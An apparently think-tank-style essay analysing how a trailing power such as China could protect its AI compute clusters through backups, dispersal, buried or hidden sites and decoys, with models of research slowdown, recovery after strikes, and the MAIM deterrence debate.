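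A single leaked list of where the AI chips are would make every decoy useless. A rival could also learn from chip sales that China had fewer AI chips than its data centers seemed to hold. The rival would then know that some sites were fake or half empty, but not which ones.

### Decoys inside a real site

Dummies of individual pieces of equipment are more practical than a whole false campus. A dummy transformer might cost a few thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of the price of a real one. A drone that relies on a camera in its last few seconds of flight might hit the dummy instead. Dummies would be less effective against a missile aimed at fixed coordinates, because a planner with older satellite images could see which transformer came first or which one the power lines run to.

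The operator may have a better chance of misleading a rival after an attack. Satellite images of Yandex's Sasovo site showed a burned-out wing, yet the company says both supercomputers there survived. An operator in that position could leave the ruined roof unrepaired and either remove the chips secretly or restart them at low power. The rival might then believe it had destroyed the chips, although it might equally well bomb the site again to make sure.

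## What protection costs in research speed and what it saves

Protecting AI clusters slows a country's research every month, but the country benefits only if an attack comes. To compare the slowdown with the benefit, planners have to measure both in months of delay, and those measurements depend on how much research slows when compute shrinks.

### Compute and research speed

A simple formula for the relation is

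research speed = (share of compute left)^a

where speed is 1 before any loss. The exponent a is small if researchers can get by with fewer chips and close to 1 if they can't. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes a lab 1.9 times as fast gives an exponent of about 0.5, which is the square root.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points to a lower figure. It models research effort as the product of cognitive labor raised to the power 0.7 and other inputs raised to the power 0.3. The 0.7 comes from American data in which labor accounts for about 70% of research and development (R&D) spending. If compute were the only other input, a would be 0.3.

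But AI companies spend very differently from an average laboratory. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending shows that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.9 billion on staff in 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai, two small Chinese developers, spent two and a half to three times as much on R&D compute as on staff. The same method gives an exponent of about 0.6 for Anthropic and 0.7 to 0.75 for the Chinese companies. It assumes that companies divide their budgets sensibly between chips and people, which is hard to check in such a young industry.

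The exponent a also depends on whether researchers can substitute for lost chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this in two ways and got opposite answers. In its baseline model, labor is a good substitute for compute, so a lab that lost chips could make up much of the loss by adding researchers. In its second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labor barely helps. Research would then slow in proportion to the lost compute, and a would be 1. The paper acknowledges that its data on research compute and wages are limited.

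AI models now do some of the research, and they run on the same chips as the experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the supply of AI labor as depending on the amount of physical compute and how efficiently the AI models use it. An attack on a cluster would therefore reduce AI labor as well as the compute available for experiments. Research speed probably depends more strongly on compute as AI does more of the work, though the paper leaves experiments and other uses of compute to later research.

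Estimates of a differ widely, so it makes sense to try several values. A program that loses half its compute keeps 81% of its research speed if a is 0.3, 71% if a is 0.5, 59% if it is 0.75 and 50% if it is 1.

### Experiments, final runs and users

The damage also depends on what the lost chips were being used for. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

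Training across distant sites would slow research as a whole much less than the extra compute for a single run suggests, because final runs use only a small share of research compute. By the higher estimate, a run spread over eight sites needs 1.5 times as much compute as a run at one site. If final runs normally take 12% of research compute, they would now take 18%, and the share left for other research would fall from 88% to 82%. By the square-root estimate, that other research would slow by 3.5%, or less than a month over two years. These are shares of spending, and experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of calculations.

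A trailing power may need fewer experiments than the leader because it can copy what works. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to use a higher share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, fits this pattern. Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. In a conflict, the leader would probably cut off access to its models, so the trailing power would have to run more of its own experiments with fewer chips.

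Compute that serves users is the obvious reserve, but some Chinese developers have little of it. At Anthropic, inference took about 40% of combined R&D and inference spending in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that inference took less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, inference took about 21% at MiniMax and only 5% at Z.ai.

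If a company with Anthropic's 2025 split of compute between research and users lost half its chips and cut off all its users, it would keep 83% of its research compute and, by the square-root estimate, 91% of its research speed. The figures would be 63% and 80% with MiniMax's split, and 52% and 72% with Z.ai's. China's large internet companies probably devote much more compute to users than MiniMax and Z.ai do, so a national program would have a bigger reserve if the government could make them give up that compute.

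### The premium

Suppose protective measures waste 10% of a program's compute. With a square-root relation, research speed falls to √0.9, or 94.9% of what it would have been. The program loses about 5.1% of its research time, which comes to

24 months × 0.051 ≈ 1.2 months

over two years. For an American company with a comfortable lead, that might be tolerable. For China, it is a large part of the distance it is trying to close. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the countries' best models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, so the premium would widen it by 40 to 60%.

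Protection also costs money that could buy chips. A program that diverts 5% of its chip budget to concrete has 5% less compute and does research about 2.5% more slowly. This matters less in China, where programs are often limited by the supply of good chips rather than by money. In that case, spending on concrete and spare electrical transformers doesn't reduce the number of chips they can buy.

Waiting to install chips can slow research more than either. Suppose a program planned to double its compute every year but held back all new chips for two years until a cavern was ready. By the end, it would have a quarter of the compute it had planned. Added up month by month, the slowdown would amount to nearly seven months of lost research, over five times the loss from wasting 10% of compute.

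### How fast lost compute comes back

The payout depends on how long an unprotected program would take to recover. If a country's compute doubles every d months, it will have 2^(t/d) times its present amount after t months. Suppose an attack destroys a share f of the compute but every planned delivery still arrives. The country then has

2^(t/d) − f

times its old compute. It is back at the old level when this equals 1, which takes

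t = d × log₂(1 + f).

The outlook is much worse if growth depends on what survived. A company that lost most of its chips might also lose the revenue that pays for new ones, or the attack might cut the supply of chips in the same proportion. Compute then grows from 1 − f at the old rate, and the country needs

t = d × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f))

to get back. For a loss of 90%, recovery takes 0.93 doubling times if deliveries continue and 3.3 if growth depends on the survivors.

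A more general formula covers the cases in between. If only a share s of planned deliveries arrives, recovery takes

t = d × log₂(1 + f ÷ s).

Setting s to 1 gives the fast recovery, and setting it to 1 − f gives the slow one. A country that lost 90% of its compute would need about 1.5 doubling times to recover if it received half its planned deliveries, and 2.2 if it received a quarter.

Compute spending at the leading American companies doubles about every six to eight months. Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, which is a doubling every 6.2 months.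 These figures track spending, which can rise faster than the number of chips when prices go up.

China's compute probably grows more slowly, because Huawei makes so few chips. In the table, we assume it doubles every 12 months. We calculate research losses by comparing the country's compute with the amount it had planned to have, using the square-root relation.

| Share of compute lost | Months to regain it, planned deliveries continue | Months to regain it, growth depends on survivors | Research lost in two years, planned deliveries continue | Research lost in two years, growth depends on survivors |
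|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.9 | 5 | 1.7 months | 3.2 months |
| 50% | 7 | 12 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 9.7 | 24 | 5.7 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 11.1 | 40 | 7.2 months | 16.4 months |

The country keeps losing research even after it regains its old level of compute, because it had planned to have more by then. If deliveries continue, the shortfall shrinks quickly, and two years after a 90% loss the country would have 78% of the compute it had planned. If growth instead depends on the compute that survived, it would still have only 10%.

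Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* provides a rough check by equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. For a country that loses 90% of its compute, and so has a tenth as much as before, the slow formula gives a lag of 20 months with a six-month doubling time, which is within that range. The 12-month doubling time assumed for China gives 40 months, so the slow recovery in the table may be too pessimistic.

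Chip supply matters more than the number of clusters that survive the first attack. A country that lost 90% of its compute but still received its planned chip deliveries would recover sooner than one that lost 75% and had to grow from what was left. China would probably receive some, but not all, of its planned deliveries, because the United States could crack down on smuggling after an attack but couldn't stop Huawei's production without attacking factories too.

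A war could interrupt chip deliveries before anyone attacked a data center. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China might well escalate over Taiwan before its leader pays serious attention to AI. A war there could stop the supply of Taiwanese-made chips, including many of those smuggled into China, and raise the chance of strikes on data centers, as the war in the Gulf did. A government that planned only for an attack at the height of an AI race might therefore be unprepared for an earlier war over Taiwan.

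### The break-even chance of attack

Insurance pays when the chance of an attack, multiplied by the months that protection would save, exceeds the premium:

chance of attack × months saved > premium.

If protection slows research by 1.2 months over two years but would save nine months in the event of an attack, it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack in those two years exceeds about 14%, or about 7% a year.

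Nine months is close to what protection would save in the slow recovery if it reduced the loss from 90% to 50% (16.4 − 7 = 9.4 months). The next table shows the same calculation with other exponents.

| Exponent a | Premium over two years | Months saved after an attack | Break-even chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 months | 7.5 months | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 months | 9.4 months | 13% |
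| 0.75 | 1.8 months | 10 months | 18% |
| 1 | 2.4 months | 9.6 months | 25% |

The exponent matters less than the disagreement about it might suggest. A higher exponent means that protection slows research more, but also that an attack would do more damage to research, so the two effects partly cancel.

Chip supply makes a bigger difference. If planned deliveries continue and a is 0.5, the same protection saves only 3.6 months, and the break-even chance rises from 13% to 34%. A country with plenty of new chips coming can replace those it loses in an attack, so it has less reason to slow its research for protection than a country like China, which can't easily replace its chips.

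Cheaper measures need much less justification. Offline checkpoints, for example, cost little and take almost no research time. Even if they saved only a month after an attack, they would be worth having if an attack were likely enough for a government to plan for.

The calculation treats the chance of attack as fixed, although protection could change it. It also treats every month as equally valuable, which may be badly wrong near the end of a race.

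### A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A 2026 simulation of strikes on data centers reached similar conclusions about replacement. Its author chose a capability target, such as AI that greatly exceeds people at AI research, and measured it in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The author estimated each country's compute over time from data on existing clusters and forecasts of chip production. China's share of the world total started at about 14% and fell to 9% by the time of the strike, because the author assumed that imports, smuggling and foreign rentals would shrink. The simulation also included a feedback loop in which more compute leads to faster improvement in algorithms. The author then removed some of the compute to see how much later each country would reach the target.

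| Strike | Targets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The largest data centers or the chip supply chain | Losing 50 to 90% of existing compute causes little delay. Losing chip production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but mainly if the strike comes early |
| Medium | Both | The peak delay is not much longer, but late strikes remain more effective |
| Maximal | Both, plus 90% of the new compute that comes online each month | The delay is much longer |

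In the simulation, even the maximal strike delayed the target by at most three years if it came in the last year before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every important field). The author's overall range for strikes is one to five years. Strikes on existing clusters have little effect in the simulation because more new compute arrives each year than the year before, as in the formula for planned deliveries. To cause a delay of several years, an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites and then keep hitting new ones.

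In another scenario tested, the government takes over 90% of the surviving and newly built compute and gives it to the leading company, which uses all of it for research. This almost cancels the effect of a medium strike. After a minimal strike on chip production, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

A country could lose most of its AI compute and still give its leading company more for research than before, by giving that company most of what survives. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had only about 20 to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose a country's leading company has 10% of the national total and uses 63% of that for research, or 6.3% of the national total. An attack then destroys 90% of the country's compute. If the company gets nine tenths of the remainder and uses it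 all for research, it has 9% of the old total for research, over 40% more than before.

That result overstates the benefit of pooling, however. A government able to pool its compute after an attack could also have done so beforehand, and its leading company would then have had 90% of the national total. Compared with that, the company still loses nine tenths of its compute in the attack. Pooling is a way to cope with a loss, but other developers lose their chips and users lose their services.

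Several of the simulation's assumptions favor the defender. The attacked country keeps building data centers at its planned pace, even though private investors would probably stop funding new ones and the government would have to pay for them instead. Algorithms are also assumed to keep improving quickly. The simulation covers only the destruction of compute, so it has little bearing on a corrupted training run, the loss of key researchers or a long power failure.

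The assumption about planned deliveries is especially doubtful for China, which relies so heavily on Nvidia chips that damage to factories in Taiwan would hurt it as well as the United States. Delays would probably fall toward the upper end of the range for China and toward the lower end for the United States.

### Four packages compared

The table compares four ways to house one gigawatt of compute, using assumed figures that are roughly consistent with the evidence on each measure. In this scenario, six strikes can knock out an open campus, one can knock out a smaller surface site, and ten can knock out a buried site (Fordow, which was much smaller, took 12 bombs). The attacker has found 40 of the 100 hidden sites. The research speeds are based on scattered sites wasting 10% of their compute, buried sites 5% and hidden sites 30%.

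| Package | Compute left after 6 strikes | After 24 strikes | After 100 strikes | Years to build | Research speed before an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One open campus | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 100% |
| 24 scattered surface sites | 75% | 0% | 0% | 1 to 2, using existing buildings | 95% |
| Four buried sites | 100% | 50% | 0% | 3 to 4.5 | 97% |
| 100 small hidden sites | 94% | 76% | 60% | 2 to 3 | 84% |

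The open campus allows the fastest research but would fare worst in a war. It may also be slower to build than scattered sites, because it needs so much power in one place. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a rapid expansion of the American power supply with gas or solar would take three to five years. Scattered sites could avoid much of that wait by using existing data centers, which already have grid connections.

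Scattered surface sites do well against a small attack. They lose 1.2 months of research over two years, and would lose another 3.2 months in the two years after six successful strikes, even with no extra deliveries to make up the loss. Hidden sites would lose only 0.7 months to the same strikes, but secrecy, repairs and training across 100 sites would already have delayed their research by 3.9 months. Even if the attack is certain, the totals are almost equal, at 4.4 months for the surface sites and 4.6 for the hidden ones, so hidden sites make sense only against a larger attack.

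Twenty-four strikes destroy all the scattered sites. The hidden sites lose about seven months of research, including both the slowdown from protecting them and the damage from the attack. Most of their advantage comes from their number, because 24 strikes would leave 76 of them even if the attacker knew every location. Secrecy starts to help when the attacker has more weapons than located targets. At 100 strikes, 60% of the hidden sites survive, but none would if the attacker knew where they all were.

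The table may overstate how well the buried sites would protect research, because it counts surviving chips. An attacker could collapse the entrances or cut the power with far fewer than ten strikes per site. If that closed all four sites for six months, research would stop for that time even though the chips were intact. Demand for compute could also grow a great deal while the sites were being built. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If that pace continued, the largest run would become 16 times bigger during a cavern's two years of construction.

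A government that doesn't know how large an attack to expect could start with the scattered sites, which are quick to build and delay research little, and add one buried site for its most valuable chips. The Third Front shows the risk of building everything at once, because China paid for that program for years before much of it was ready.

### When a trailing power can't afford any delay

Counting the months of delay is a good measure of the damage only if the damage grows steadily with the delay. A trailing power may instead believe that catching up no longer helps after some point. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone. A government that believed this would care more about whether it arrived too late than about its average delay.

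The break-even chance is then the wrong test. Suppose the country has a margin of time it can lose before it is too far behind. With the earlier figures, protection delays research by 1.2 months before an attack. An attack would add 7 months of delay with protection or 16.4 without it, assuming the slow recovery.

If the margin is between about 8 and 16 months, the country survives an attack only if it has protected its clusters. If the margin is between 1.2 and 8 months, the country can absorb the delay caused by the same protection, but an attack ruins it with or without that protection. With a margin of three months, it would have to keep the loss below about 14% of its compute. In the comparison above, the buried and hidden sites both stay below that limit against six strikes but not against 24, and the hidden sites' delay of 3.9 months is already longer than the margin. If the margin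 is less than 1.2 months, the delay from protection makes the country too late even if nobody attacks.

Delays could set a country back further as AI takes over AI research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automates research at a company. At a steady rate, it would roughly triple every month, so a delay of 1.2 months would leave a country with about a quarter of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. The guess is very uncertain, but even with much slower growth, losing a month in that year would be a bigger setback than losing a month now.

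A trailing power in this position would gain 1.2 months over two years by skipping protection and avoiding a 5% slowdown, which helps only if the race is that close. If the leader is nine months ahead, the trailing power loses the race whether or not it protects its clusters, unless it can rely on something other than speed, such as an agreement or a mistake by the leader.

Protection that takes almost no research time is worthwhile in every case. Fire walls, spare transformers and offline checkpoints mostly just cost money. A program can also prepare measures that would slow research without using them yet. For example, it can rehearse training across distant sites but keep its largest runs on one fast campus until an attack seems a greater danger than falling behind. The risk in waiting for a clear warning is that the attack itself may be the first sign that the rival has decided to act.

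## How protection changes a rival's decision to attack

Protecting clusters can change how likely an attack is, as well as how much damage it does. A leading rival that expects to gain little from a strike may decide against it. But the rival may also see the construction as a sign that the trailing power is preparing to rush to build superintelligence, and attack before the work is finished.

### The case for leaving data centers exposed

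The best-known proposal, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), recommends that states not protect their clusters too well. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. States that expect sabotage should be less willing to make an all-out bid for dominance. If one tried anyway, its rivals could covertly interfere with its training runs, then attack physically if that failed.

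The proposal assumes that AI projects are easier to damage than to defend, because data centers are large, hot and exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues say that burying a data center takes three to five times as long as building it on the surface, and that a rival could sabotage the work during construction. A campus that takes two years to build on the surface would therefore take six to ten years to build underground. Based on the rough excavation figures, a gigawatt cavern might take only three to four and a half years, but that still gives a rival plenty of time to sabotage it.

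Hendrycks and colleagues want states to stay vulnerable on purpose. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so each remained exposed to the other's retaliation. Similar understandings could discourage states from fortifying data centers. They also favor remote sites, where a strike would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Openness, including inspections, would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data center that only serves consumers.

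A trailing power that builds its clusters in remote areas puts fewer people in danger, but it also gives an attacker one less reason to hesitate. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that a government can make its threats of retaliation more believable by placing likely targets near civilians.

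A leading United States may be more likely to sabotage China than the other way around, although most of the debate about MAIM concerns Chinese sabotage of a leading United States. According to *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the probability of war over AI is low, but states seem more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people) than to prevent one. If the United States reached AGI with China three to nine months behind, it would have only those months to decide whether to attack. China could not dig a cavern in that time, so any protection would have to be in place already.

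### Why the threat of sabotage might fail

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can identify the attacker and almost certainly retaliate. AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a war. Sabotage also may not stop an AI project, because its owner could rebuild the data centers or move the training runs. Underground or widely distributed clusters would be hard to disrupt, and concealed ones might keep a rival from noticing the project in time.

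The victim could also retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They sketch an alternative to MAIM in which the United States hardens its AI projects, makes its progress hard to judge and commits to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. China has nuclear weapons and could adopt a similar strategy, but most other trailing countries could not.

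Another weakness is that sabotage mostly causes delay. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that delay is unlikely to deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged and slowed each other's AI projects. He had yet to see a scenario in which hacking, spying or even military strikes stopped AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

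Jason Ross Arnold is more worried about whether rivals can see each other's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress because better algorithms can matter just as much. China's DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, at many labs with several sites each, which would be hard for any intelligence service to track.

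A government that cannot see a rival's AI work clearly could miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false alarm. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a surge toward superintelligence. If each side knew that the other might make such a mistake, both would have a reason to strike first.

Scattering and hiding clusters would make false alarms more likely. But if chip counts are as poor a guide as Arnold thinks, leaving clusters in the open would reassure a rival less than Hendrycks and colleagues hope. Chip counts could also become less informative over time. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and a country could hide the small cluster it required.

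### The reply, and what hardening reveals

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the threat alone would force the rival to divert resources from research to protection. Proving who carried out the sabotage also matters little, they argue, since the aim is to disable the project rather than to punish its owner. They suggest AI research carried out entirely by AI as a red line. They say most projections have that process taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

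Hendrycks and Khoja think that data centers are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that defending against every kind of sabotage would badly hurt a country's competitiveness. These are fair objections to a rushed program of caverns and air gaps, but not to cheap measures such as fire walls, spare transformers and offline checkpoints.

Their most worrying claim for a trailing power is about motives. If a state hardens its project and refuses demands for transparency, they write, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. How much the hardening really reveals depends on what a frightened but peaceful state would do. Suppose the leading rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the trailing power is making a dash for superintelligence. A state making a dash would harden its clusters 90% of the time, and a state that merely feared an attack would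 do so 60% of the time. On seeing the hardening, the leading rival should raise its estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

If the trailing power also refuses inspections, which 90% of racing states and 30% of peaceful ones would do, the estimated chance that it is racing rises to 53%. If 80% of peaceful states would refuse, it rises only to 30%. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that hardening alone is weak evidence of racing, because any state that feared being bombed would harden its clusters. China has many ordinary reasons to keep foreign inspectors out, so a refusal shouldn't count as strong evidence either, though alarmed officials in Washington might think it did.

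### When a strike stops being worthwhile

Mazarr makes the strongest case that protection keeps the peace, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. He wants the United States and China to pledge not to attack each other's AI programs, and the United States to harden, disperse and hide enough of its AI infrastructure to make an attack pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend deterring conflict over AI by making the American AI industry more resilient.

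Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small and uneven steps, so that no government feels it must strike at once or lose everything. If he is wrong, a government might break a pledge the first time it is seriously alarmed. His advice is also meant for the country with the most compute. A trailing power would find it harder to make an attack pointless because it has fewer chips to disperse.

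Imperfect protection can still deter an attack. In the slow-recovery estimate, an unprotected trailing power loses 16.4 months of research to an attack, while a protected one loses 7 months. The table shows how the leading rival would decide if it cared only about the length of the delay.

| Shortest delay worth an attack, in the rival's view | If the clusters are unprotected | If the clusters are protected |
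|---|---|---|
| 5 months | It attacks | It attacks |
| 12 months | It attacks | It holds back |
| 20 months | It holds back | It holds back |

Protection prevents the attack only in the middle row. A war between nuclear powers could be so destructive that the leading rival would presumably risk one only to cause a long delay, so the lower two rows seem more realistic for missile strikes. Cyberattacks differ because the attacker loses little by trying, and Mueller points out that a small chance of success then does little to discourage it. Hardening and dispersal might therefore deter missile strikes, but a trailing power should expect cyberattacks whatever it builds.

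### The danger during construction

A leading rival that can bomb the clusters at any time can afford to wait and see whether the trailing power becomes a threat. Once a cavern is under way, waiting may mean losing the chance. Let B be the value to the rival of stopping a real threat, C the full cost of an attack, including any war that follows, and p the chance that the threat is real. If the rival can wait until it is sure, an attack makes sense when

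B > C.

If it has to strike early, and a later strike would be useless, an attack makes sense only when

p × B > C.

If the chance that an attack stops the threat (p) is 20%, stopping the threat would have to be worth five times the cost of the attack, compared with only 1.25 times if p is 80%. Construction is therefore most dangerous if it starts late, when the leading rival already believes that the trailing power is close to something decisive. If work on a cavern began years earlier, the rival would watch it with satellites and spies but probably wouldn't bomb it.

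The few relevant cases offer mixed evidence on whether a rival will attack a site before it is finished. When the United States learned that Iran was building Fordow, which it knew about by 2009, the United States had no bomb that could destroy the finished plant. This gave it a reason to strike early, but it did not attack until 2025. Pickaxe Mountain, under construction since 2020, was not hit in either of two wars. But Ukraine struck Sberbank's data center in Balakovo before it opened. Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so it risked much less by attacking than the United States would by bombing China.

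Dispersal avoids much of this danger. If China put each new batch of chips into several existing data centers, an attack would become a little less rewarding every few months, and a rival would have no opening date by which it had to attack.

### Attacks on power grids, factories and people

A rival that can't destroy the clusters may attack something else. Mueller's list of possible targets includes chip factories, power supplies, labs, the models and the people who build them. He warns that protecting only some of these may achieve little, since the attacker can attack the weak points that remain. Abecassis thinks that if sabotage can't guarantee that AI projects fail, states will need to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hardening a cluster could then put the public in more danger, for example if the rival attacked the national power grid.

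An attack on chip factories might be worse for China than one on data centers, because recovery depends heavily on new chips. If China fortified its clusters but left Huawei's suppliers exposed, a rival might attack the suppliers instead, and the delay could be longer than if China had done nothing.

Strong cybersecurity could push an attacker toward violence. Delaney ranks the attacker's options from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage through assassinations to missiles and nuclear weapons, and thinks the more violent ones are much less likely. He suggests that people who favor MAIM stop short of the strictest security standard, so that a worried rival could use a cyberattack instead of a missile. That would leave a trailing power worse off, because it is far more likely to face hackers than bombers. One reader of Delaney's review expects that a state whose cyberattacks stop working would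 speed up its own AI program rather than turn to force.

### Open and secret protection

Some measures protect compute without hiding how much there is. A rival can still count the chips at a site with thick walls, and backups don't add any chips. The ratings in the table are judgments that assume the trailing power declares its sites, except where a measure depends on secrecy.

| Measure | Can the rival still count the chips? | How it reduces the gain from an attack | Main danger |
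|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups and spare parts | Yes | Work resumes sooner | Very little |
| Visible walls, nets and air defenses | Yes | Small weapons do less damage | The rival uses bigger weapons |
| Many known sites | Yes, with more effort | No single loss is decisive | Monitoring becomes harder |
| A declared cavern | Yes, if inspectors can enter | Chips survive most strikes | Attack during construction |
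| Decoy data centers | Poorly | The rival wastes weapons | The rival overestimates the program |
| Secret clusters | No | The rival can't hit what it can't find | Discovery looks like a secret dash |

In peacetime, decoys could give the leading rival more reason to fear China's program, because 24 convincing fake sites beside 24 real ones could make the program look twice as big.

Secret clusters also make agreements harder. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is already in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military uses look alike, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose valuable secrets. MIRI suggests that limits on chip production or on large concentrations of compute would be easier to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues)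 proposes halting dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available. A trailing power could benefit from such a deal because the leader would have to stop too. But the leader would be unlikely to sign if it thought several hundred thousand chips were unaccounted for.

Declaring every site is risky because it gives the rival a list of targets. The risk is smaller for large sites that the rival has probably found already, and smaller still if those sites are numerous and well protected. Visible protection can therefore make openness safer for a trailing power. Mazarr's plan is less clear about openness, because it calls for hiding parts of the American AI program while learning as much as possible about China's. If both countries did this, each would be trying to cut off the other's main source of reassurance.

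China would provoke the United States least by starting with backups, spare parts and fire walls, and then spreading new chips among data centers that the United States can find. It could keep the locations of its checkpoints and encryption keys secret without alarming anyone, because they add no computing capacity. If it also wanted a cavern, it would do best to start early, announce its size and purpose, and put only a modest share of its chips inside. Mueller also supports, without reservation, the ability to trace covert attacks to whoever carried them out.

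Even this program might frighten a leading rival determined to see a threat. If the Chinese government became convinced that it would be attacked whatever it did, it would find secret clusters more attractive, because it would have little trust left to lose.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Present estimates of how states would behave are mostly guesses. Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI by at least six months at about 25%. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it then carries out serious sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. If protection cut the chance of sabotage to 40%, the total would fall to 17%. If protection instead provoked China and raised the chance of sabotage to 80%, the total would rise to 34%. Estimates of whether the leader would attack are just as uncertain.

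War games could test the effect more directly. Experienced officials could play versions of the same crisis in which the trailing power's clusters are exposed, openly hardened or hidden, and researchers could compare how often each version led to an attack. Researchers would need about 90 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack rates of 30% and 50%. Because players risk nothing real, the comparison between versions would be more reliable than the attack rates themselves.

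Historians could also compare how often states attacked protected nuclear sites before completion with how often they attacked exposed ones. They would have to account for governments' tendency to fortify the sites they most expect to lose. Russia and the Emirates are both considering underground data centers, which may soon provide new cases. If Ukraine or Iran made a special effort to hit the construction sites, that would be evidence that construction is a dangerous period, at least between countries already in conflict.
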